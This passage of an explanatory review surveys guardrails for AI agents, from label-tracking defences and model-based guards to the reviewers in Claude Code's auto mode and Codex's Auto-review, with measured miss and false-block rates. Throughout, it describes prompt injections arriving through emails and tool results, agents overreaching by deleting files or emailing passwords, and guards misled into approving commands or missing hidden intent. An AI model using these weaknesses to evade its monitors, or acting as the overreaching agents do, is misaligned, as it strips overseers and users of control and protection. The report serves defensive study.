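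Better models cannot complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the label checks prevent. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, both CaMeL and their extension blocked 17 of the 97 tasks, even though there was no attack. In another 22, the plan failed to do what the user wanted.

No attack in the AgentDojo tests broke FIDES's rules. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that they were not real breaches. The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets, while a shop using FIDES would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed and do not report its overhead.

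RTBAS lost fewer tasks. With GPT-4o and no attacks, completion fell by 10% when a language model did the screening and by 7.4% when the small network did. But they completed only 22% and 33% of Slack tasks, respectively, because many of those tasks involve acting on untrusted websites. The tests skipped every call that would have needed confirmation, so real users could recover some of the lost tasks by approving those calls. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules, but it roughly doubled running time and price. An average banking task took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents with the language-model screener, compared with 4.4 seconds and 1.5 cents without protection.

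Kravchenko and colleagues did not test APPA on AgentDojo. They report that frontier models now resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without any defence, and that its tasks are too short to show whether an agent can recover from a refusal. If they are right about the attacks, AgentDojo can still measure how much a guardrail hinders current models, but it reveals little about how well the guardrail protects them.

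APPA was also tested on two other suites with three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentThreatBench, it completed 64% to 77% of tasks, and none of 720 runs ended in a successful attack. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer corporate scenarios, it completed 88% to 90%, with no successful attack in 600 runs. Without the suggested remedies, completion on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 35%, and without temporary branches it fell to 56.5%, though attacks still failed in both cases. This is good evidence that recovery can save many legitimate tasks, but the runs repeat a small number of scenarios.

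*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to track data flows and runs a single ordinary agent loop. With the same models, TACIT completed a similar share of AgentDojo tasks to CaMeL, so separating the planner from the reader may not be the main reason that CaMeL loses tasks.

### What the labels do not cover

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's input as trusted. If a dishonest clerk types in his own account number, the refund passes the label check, so the shop would still need its rules on amounts and approvals.

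A wrong label also defeats the check. In one AgentDojo case, RTBAS missed an injection in text written by the user because the researchers had labelled that text as trusted. Tools can also remove a label by accident. Suppose the assistant copies a thief's account number from an email into the customer's profile, and the shop treats profiles as trusted. The next time the assistant looks up the profile, the number will be labelled as trusted.

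Labels do not show whether a statement is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email could trick the second model into returning an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. FIDES can also leak a little private information, because anyone who sees which tools an agent calls may infer something about the data behind its choices. Preventing this would require banning almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

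The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text determines the plan. When the refund assistant handles new messages without a clerk, its only trusted instruction is to deal with whatever has arrived, so a planner that cannot read the email cannot choose between issuing a refund and answering a question. Even a refund to the original card is difficult, because the order number comes from the email. Under FIDES's rules, a lookup result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the card number from the shop's own database would be untrusted too.

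The shop could get around this by restricting what the email can determine. It could use the sender's verified address to find that customer's orders, then let the second model choose one order from the list and one action from a short menu. A malicious email could still trigger an undeserved refund, but the money would go to the card that paid for the order. A clerk would have to handle any request that did not fit the menu.

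## How does a second model judge an agent's actions?

Someone has to read the customer's message to apply a rule such as "refund only genuine damage". A model-based guardrail uses a second language model for this, separate from the one that runs the agent. The second model receives a record of what the agent has done or is about to do and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, already have reviewers like this.

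Suppose a customer writes that her kettle works well but is a duller blue than in the photo, and the assistant requests a $38 refund with the reason "damaged". A code check allows the refund because the amount is under the limit, the money goes back to the card used for the purchase, and the customer has logged in. A second model that reads the email can detect that the kettle isn't damaged.

### From content filters to agent guards

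The first guard models checked text rather than actions. In 2023, Meta fine-tuned a general language model to create Llama Guard, which labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe using a list of hazards that developers can customise. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, from the same year, is a toolkit for chaining checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls. Each check can be a keyword match or a call to a classifier, but *AgentTrust* notes that the checks do not reason about sequences of actions.

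LlamaFirewall (2025) monitors agents with two detectors. PromptGuard 2 screens incoming text for prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training. AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. If either detector finds a problem, LlamaFirewall ends the run.

Content filters work poorly on agents because a harmful tool call often contains no harmful language. For example, a call that refunds $38 looks the same whether the money goes to the customer's account or a thief's. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 3.8% of the 497 unsafe trajectories in ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent trajectories, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.9%. The filters do better when the user openly asks for something harmful. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe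 tool calls in trajectories from AgentHarm, where the requests are malicious, but only 22% in trajectories from AgentDojo, where the attack arrives through a tool result.

### Guards that read the trajectory

GuardAgent (2024) was an early attempt to have one agent check another, using rules that developers wrote by hand for each application. ShieldAgent (2025) extracts checkable rules from written documents and reasons over them, while AGrail (2025) generates its own list of checks and refines it from task to task. This reasoning takes time, and Mou and colleagues measured 8.75 seconds per check for AGrail running on GPT-4o. They estimate about 10 seconds for ShieldAgent, whose code is not public. Their own guard, TS-Guard, took 1.36 seconds and was more accurate.

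TS-Guard is one of a newer group of guards that use a single trained model to make the whole judgement. AgentDoG 1.5, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is another. It comes in sizes from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a much larger agent with little extra compute. The laboratory trained it on only about 1,000 examples, selected from a larger pool by how much each was expected to improve the guard. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations that accompany the examples.

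AgentDoG 1.5 treats a trajectory as unsafe if any step was unsafe. A trajectory in which the agent read an injected instruction and ignored it counts as safe. For an unsafe trajectory, the guard can label the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. If the shop's assistant had refunded a thief, the source would be an injected email, the failure would be trusting an unverified account number, and the harm would be financial loss.

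### How RePolicy reaches a verdict

Rules differ between businesses and tasks, so a guard may first have to find the ones that apply. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find and apply these rules. Its library holds 30 rule sets with 358 clauses in total. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent reads a file of passwords and emails them to an outside contractor without asking the user.

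1. RePolicy receives the full trajectory, including the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results. It also receives a short description of what each rule set covers, but not the rules themselves.
2. It requests the rule sets that seem relevant, up to five at once. Here it requests the one on messages sent outside the organisation.
3. Ordinary software returns the full text. Among other things, the rules require the user to authorise the recipient, and to confirm explicitly before any passwords leave the organisation.
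4. RePolicy writes a short explanation that compares the agent's behaviour with those rules. The agent sent passwords to an outsider, and the user had authorised neither the message nor the recipient.
5. It returns the label "unsafe".

An audit after the run is too late to keep the passwords from the contractor. Jiang and colleagues tested RePolicy only on recorded trajectories, so their results don't show how well it would block actions during a run. To do that, it would have to judge an unfinished trajectory, with less evidence about where the agent is heading. RePolicy also assumes that the library contains a suitable rule set. If the shop had rules about refunds but none about store credit, the guard would have nothing relevant to retrieve.

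### Reinforcement learning for the guard

Reinforcement learning trains these guards to map an agent's trajectory to a verdict and leaves the agent unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned RePolicy on 5,000 worked examples. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. RePolicy generated 16 answers for each trajectory, and each answer earned the reward

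R = 0.1F + 0.3S + 0.6V.

F is 1 if the answer has the correct format, S is 1 if the retrieved rule sets include the right one, and V is 1 if the verdict is correct. Otherwise each is 0. GRPO then computes an advantage, A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With four correctly formatted answers, for example, the numbers would be:

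| Rule set | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| wrong | right | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| right | wrong | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 | −1.34 |

A correct verdict based on the wrong rules still gets a positive advantage here. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the written explanation follows from the rules, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the guard judged correctly. To discourage shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues shuffled and renumbered the rule sets for every example and mixed in decoys.

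Most of RePolicy's improvement came from the worked examples, before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged trajectories that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard flags). Average F1 across six test sets rose from 58.5 to 87.0 with the worked examples, then to 88.2 with reinforcement learning (GRPO). On OpenAgentSafety, which records agents using real browsers and file systems, GRPO lowered F1 from 72.2 to 62.8.

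GRPO had a clearer effect on retrieval. The share of trajectories where the retrieved rule sets included the right one rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. However, RePolicy also learned to request more rule sets, 3.2 on average instead of 1.9. The reward requires only that the right one be included, so some of the gain may come from requesting more rule sets rather than choosing better.

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard to judge each tool call before it runs. The guard determines whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call results from an injection, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong answer. This raised F1 and reduced false alarms compared with rewarding the safety rating alone, probably because the question about injection makes the guard connect the attack to the particular call rather than treating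 every call after an injection as suspect.

Unlike RePolicy, TS-Guard did best with reinforcement learning alone. Mou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning it on examples first made its answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to compare. The two guards use different base models and data, so these results don't establish which training method is better.

Other developers have changed the reward to fix particular weaknesses. *StepGuard* (2026) rewards a guard for naming the type of risk only when its safety verdict is correct, and modifies GRPO to narrow the gap between the guard's performance on safe and unsafe actions. AgentDoG 1.5 scores the source, failure and harm separately, because a single total would not show which of them the guard got right.

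### How often the guards err

The error rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo trajectories, 352 of them unsafe. TS-Guard and GPT-4o can rate a call as controversial, so their error rates depend on whether the operator blocks such calls.

| Guard | Controversial calls | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
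| Llama Guard 3 | no such rating | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | blocked | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | allowed | 1% | 21% |
| TS-Guard | blocked | 11% | 7% |
| TS-Guard | allowed | 47% | 1% |

GPT-4o caught nearly everything, but it also tended to flag harmless calls when the history contained an injection. TS-Guard is much more useful, and its training data contained no AgentDojo trajectories. Its false-block rate would still be a problem in long runs, because 30 acceptable calls would have about a 90% chance of at least one needless block if errors were independent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how well today's leading models work as judges.

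On ATBench, the best version of AgentDoG 1.5 missed 24% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged about 19% of safe ones. GPT-5.4 missed 13% but wrongly flagged about 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 26% and wrongly flagged 23%. A model with 4 billion parameters can therefore judge trajectories about as well as much larger ones, but none of these models is accurate enough to approve refunds on its own.

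Jiang and colleagues report much better results for RePolicy, whose average F1 of 88.2 beat all 19 systems they compared it with, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (84.2), GPT-5.4 (83.1) and Llama Guard 4 (42.2). But the average is less impressive than it looks, because 74% of the test trajectories are unsafe and one of the six test sets contains no safe ones. A guard that flagged everything would average 79.8, ahead of every specialised guard in the comparison except RePolicy. On OpenAgentSafety, the same guard would score 79.1, well above RePolicy's 62.8.

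RePolicy's F1 of 99.4 on ATBench is stronger evidence. Half of ATBench's trajectories are safe, and the score implies only about six errors in 1,000. But GPT-5.4 scores 96.8 on ATBench in the same comparison and 76.7 in *AgentDoG 1.5*. On another test set, R-Judge, AgentDoG 1.5 scores 71.0 in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 92.7 in its developers' own. Different prompts and test-set versions may explain these discrepancies. The discrepancies matter more than most of the gaps between guards, so a single paper's ranking is a poor basis for choosing a guard.

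### Stopping the agent or telling it why

A guard's usefulness also depends on what the harness does with the verdict. LlamaFirewall ends the run after an unsafe verdict, which also abandons the user's legitimate task. Mou and colleagues built TS-Flow, which instead returns TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it try something else. They compared the two on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o.

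| | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, run ended | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard, analysis returned | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The agent needs the judge's analysis as well as its verdict. Returning the analysis doubled the number of completed tasks, while the judge stopped almost the same share of attacks with or without it. In tests on Agent Security Bench with an agent based on Qwen2.5, attacks succeeded in 26% of cases when the agent saw only the safety rating and in 7% when it saw the judge's full output.

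Explanations helped much less in Sankar and colleagues' tests of LeanGuard, possibly because of what the guardrail blocked. When a guardrail stops an injected call, the agent can still work on the user's task. But LeanGuard often stopped the action the customer wanted, and no explanation could make that action permissible.

Feedback lengthened the model's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5. Runs became shorter because the agent no longer worked on the attacker's task, and GPT-4o averaged 3.8 steps instead of 6.4. At 1.36 seconds per check, the guard would add about five seconds to such a run. That delay is acceptable for answering email, but a rule takes only milliseconds.

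### What to leave to a model judge

The main argument for model judges is that they can apply rules that code cannot express. About a quarter of the rules that Hong and colleagues examined were of this kind. A judge can also recognise a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

However, a judge's mistakes are hard to predict. The shop can read its refund rule to see what it will block, but it can't inspect a model's parameters to learn which emails the model will misread. A good average score on one test set doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Agent-C's lead over the model judge DynaGuard suggests that code is the better choice where it can enforce a rule. A judge built on a model similar to the agent's may also miss the same problems the agent misses.

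The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. It needs the customer's email to decide whether a kettle is damaged, but the email can contain instructions aimed at the judge. Hiding the email would protect the judge from those instructions but leave it with no evidence. A dishonest customer might also mislead the judge without injecting instructions, by falsely claiming that the kettle arrived cracked.

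*AgentTrust* limits the harm from a deceived model by checking its written rules first and consulting a model, if the operator has enabled one, only when the rules give no clear answer. It then takes the stricter of the two verdicts, so the model cannot overturn a block. If the model is unavailable, the action goes to review. The shop could do the same, with code enforcing the refund limit and the choice of card, and a model judging the claim of damage. Someone who fooled the model could then get an undeserved refund, but only within the limit and only to the card used for the purchase. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues do not recommend RePolicy as the only safeguard in high-stakes uses.

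### Guards that change during use

Most guards stay fixed after deployment, even as new attacks appear. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts both the guard and the harness around an unchanged agent. After every task, it uses the trajectory and feedback on the outcome to update written material in the harness: safety instructions, remembered lessons, procedures, permissions and rules for acting on the guard's verdicts. In one example, an agent guessed which power grid a user meant by "the northern sector" and sent out a maintenance crew, and SafeCoEvo saved the failure as a lesson for later tasks.

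The guard itself, a version of AgentDoG 1.5, changes more slowly. After 512 tasks, SafeCoEvo retrains it by reinforcement learning on its accumulated verdicts. The training penalises the guard most for calling an unsafe action safe, but it also penalises false alarms so that the guard does not learn to block everything.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system on 1,024 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent.

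| | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.7% | 19.2% |
| Agent with AgentDoG 1.5 as a fixed guard | 28.1% | 24.6% |
| SafeCoEvo without updates | 28.4% | 39.6% |
| SafeCoEvo, harness updated | 18.0% | 67.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, harness and guard updated | 14.0% | 70.0% |

Most of the gain from adaptation came from the written updates, which people can read and correct, rather than from retraining the guard. On ATBench, retraining cut the guard's miss rate from 27.3% to 24.5% but raised its false-alarm rate from 10.4% to 11.7%.

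Adaptation improved results on new tasks from one benchmark but worsened them on another. In unseen scenarios from Agent Security Bench, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised safe completion from 2% to 88%. On 100 new tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, many of which involve no attacker, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% and safe completion fell from 67% to 59%. Further retraining on all 1,024 tasks only brought these figures back to 17% and 65%. This may be because deliberate attacks resemble one another more than accidents do, so experience with them is easier to reuse.

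SafeCoEvo also had the test suites' scores, which showed how each task had turned out. A shop has no such scores. It would hear from customers whose refunds the guard had wrongly refused, but a customer who received $38 for an undamaged kettle has no reason to report the mistake.

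## Which guardrails run in deployed agents, and how often do they err?

The best-documented guardrails in daily use belong to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents edit a developer's files and run shell commands. A single command can delete a folder or upload a password, so both products have a mode that asks for the developer's approval first. Each company has also built a second model that can review these requests in the developer's place. Most of the published error rates for these reviewer models come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

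### Approval fatigue

Manual approval protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for a shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

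Some users have lost files while running agents without checks. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic reviewer, and the model made a mistake while setting up a temporary folder.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

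1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every `python` command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

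The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

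Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own messages so that they can't influence the classifier to approve something, and it removes tool results because injected instructions usually arrive there. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

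When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. Withholding both of these and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the agent's environment, such as whether an upload's destination is public.

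The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an injection.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three consecutive denials or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the process.

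### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage receives the same material and reasons through the case before it answers. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False blocks on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
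|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can overturn a block but doesn't review actions that the first stage allowed, so adding it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. The rates in the table imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

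Adding the second stage makes the system much more usable. If errors were independent, 30 acceptable calls would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one needless block with the first stage alone, and an 11% chance with both. But about one in six real overreaching actions got through, and with only 52 examples, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer in the shop could make the same mistake by treating a clerk's message to "sort this customer out" as consent to a $400 refund.

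Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every command. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company still recommended running it in isolated environments.

### Codex begins with a sandbox

Codex sends far fewer actions to a reviewer because a sandbox limits them first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default settings on a developer's machine block network access and let Codex write only to its workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders). The operating system enforces these limits. Even inside the workspace, some folders stay read-only, including the project's version history and Codex's own settings.

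Codex can edit files and run commands inside these limits without asking. To go beyond them, for example to download a package, it has to request approval, which by default comes from the user.

Companies can add rules for particular commands and websites. OpenAI (2026) describes the rules for its own engineers, which let Codex view proposed code changes without approval and block a public text-sharing site. Codex needs approval to access unfamiliar websites. Administrators can set requirements that users cannot override.

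Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the proposed action, the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up more information as long as it changes nothing.

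OpenAI therefore shows its reviewer the tool results that Anthropic removes. This gives the reviewer more evidence but exposes it to injected instructions. The shorter record did better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests measured overreach with Anthropic's own classifier, so they don't show which choice is better for Codex.

The reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions if the rules permit them. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it, and it blocks critical-risk actions. If the review times out or fails, the action doesn't run.

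After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, and some rules allow no override.

### How often Auto-review objects

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

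| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped for the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, which is consistent with the roughly 200-fold drop that Trębacz and colleagues report. They also report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

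In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1%. If the users were always right, its false-block rate was 0.9%. If some users approved dangerous actions out of habit, as is likely, a few of the denials were correct and the rate was lower. The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed.

OpenAI used artificial cases to estimate how often the reviewer misses harmful actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, counting only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional missed actions too minor to block. On a difficult test set for monitoring agents, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1%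 of trajectories.

These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the test cases differ, but both reviewers did worse on overreach than on data leaks or injections. This makes sense, because sending passwords to a stranger is wrong under almost any instructions, while a deletion may be what the user wanted.

OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review's reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not present the system as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that it does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

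### People compared with the classifier

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous actions people miss. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

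| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

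The artificial setting probably made people look worse at checking prompts than they are. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or data of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that security mattered. The dangerous command replaced the text of a routine prompt, so nothing in their work gave them a reason to expect it. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people stop reading prompts in long sessions, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often developers would approve deleting their own database.

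People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions warranted refusal, so they had more reason to pay attention than a developer who has already approved dozens of harmless commands.

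In Yan's other two groups, the effect of an escalation depended heavily on the person who received it. In one group, a model approved some routine actions and escalated the rest to the participant. It escalated all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of them. In the other group, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about, and blocked only 40% of the overreach. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is technically overreach but would do little harm.

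Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

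Along with these results, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this default now covers interactive sessions on every plan, while automated runs without a user still start in manual mode. The change seems reasonable for people who approve nearly everything. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

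### Tests by outsiders

The least favourable result comes from requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such requests and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, partly because many were file edits, which never reach the classifier. Of the unauthorised actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70%. It also wrongly blocked 32% of acceptable actions.

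Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. The result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier struggles to decide what a user has consented to. The test dates from April 2026, before several of Anthropic's improvements.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which the obvious solution does damage, and found a modest benefit. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks when it ran every command without approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. The share of tasks completed without harm also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%, partly because the agent refused or paused more often. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are better evidence about Anthropic's rules and design than about the product with Anthropic's own models.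 The unguarded agent also ran in a different harness, which may account for some of the gap.

Auto mode helped less when the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. On a second test set built around such tools, harmful outcomes fell only from 71.6% to 62.7%. For example, a classifier that reads only the command can't determine whether `make clean` would delete temporary files or source code, because that depends on the contents of a separate file.

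Wu and colleagues propose running the command before judging it. Their system, Caper, runs it in an isolated container with no network access and records the effects, such as which files changed. A second model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. With Caper in place of auto mode's classifier, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. The shop could not use this for refunds, because restoring a container doesn't bring back money already sent.

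Wu and colleagues did not test Codex. Codex's reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, and most of the damage in these tasks happens inside the sandbox.

The one test of both products comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Anthropic reports these attack success rates:

| | Checks switched off | Automatic review on |
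|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Codex's controls made a larger difference, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds, but the sandbox may account for some of that reduction, because switching off the checks also removes the sandbox. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software rather than the companies' products, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

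The zero also applies only to those 72 scenarios. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a different attack on auto mode, which Rehberger reported in August 2026. The attack succeeded in more than half of a very small number of runs.

Attack tests can improve a guardrail. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had not received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

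### What developers have to add themselves

A company that builds its own agent, as the refund shop would, usually starts from a framework, a kit of parts for the agent loop. As of late 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain mainly supplied hooks, which are points in the loop where the developer's own code can inspect a message or tool call and stop it. LangChain also included ready-made steps for human approval and for detecting personal data. Microsoft Foundry offered more, with hosted classifiers for harmful content and prompt injection. These general checks don't include the shop's $50 approval limit or its rule about the original card, so the shop would have to write those itself and attach them to a hook.

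Some companies also use hooks to adapt finished agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes how an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a substitute for auto mode before it existed. His hook sent every pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person.

The companies in Vorwerck's article supplement auto mode's classifier with fixed rules and human checks. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. At Garner Health, the platform engineering manager does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. One engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to checking every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. The article names only satisfied customers, so it is poor evidence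 of how well auto mode works.

All of these controls act while the agent runs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in their accounts of auto mode and Auto-review, reports training its agent under an explicit safety budget, meaning a set limit on the expected total penalty for unsafe actions. Trębacz and colleagues say only that OpenAI trains the Codex model "to obey policy", meaning written rules, and give no figure for how often it may break them.

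## How does safe reinforcement learning build a constraint into training?

Safe reinforcement learning trains a model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected harm within a set limit. The refund assistant could practise on thousands of simulated complaints, with a reward of 1 for each complaint it resolves and a harm score of 1 for each run that includes an improper refund. The shop would choose the limit, for example improper refunds in at most 1% of runs, and training would search for the policy that resolves the most complaints within it.

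### Reward under a budget

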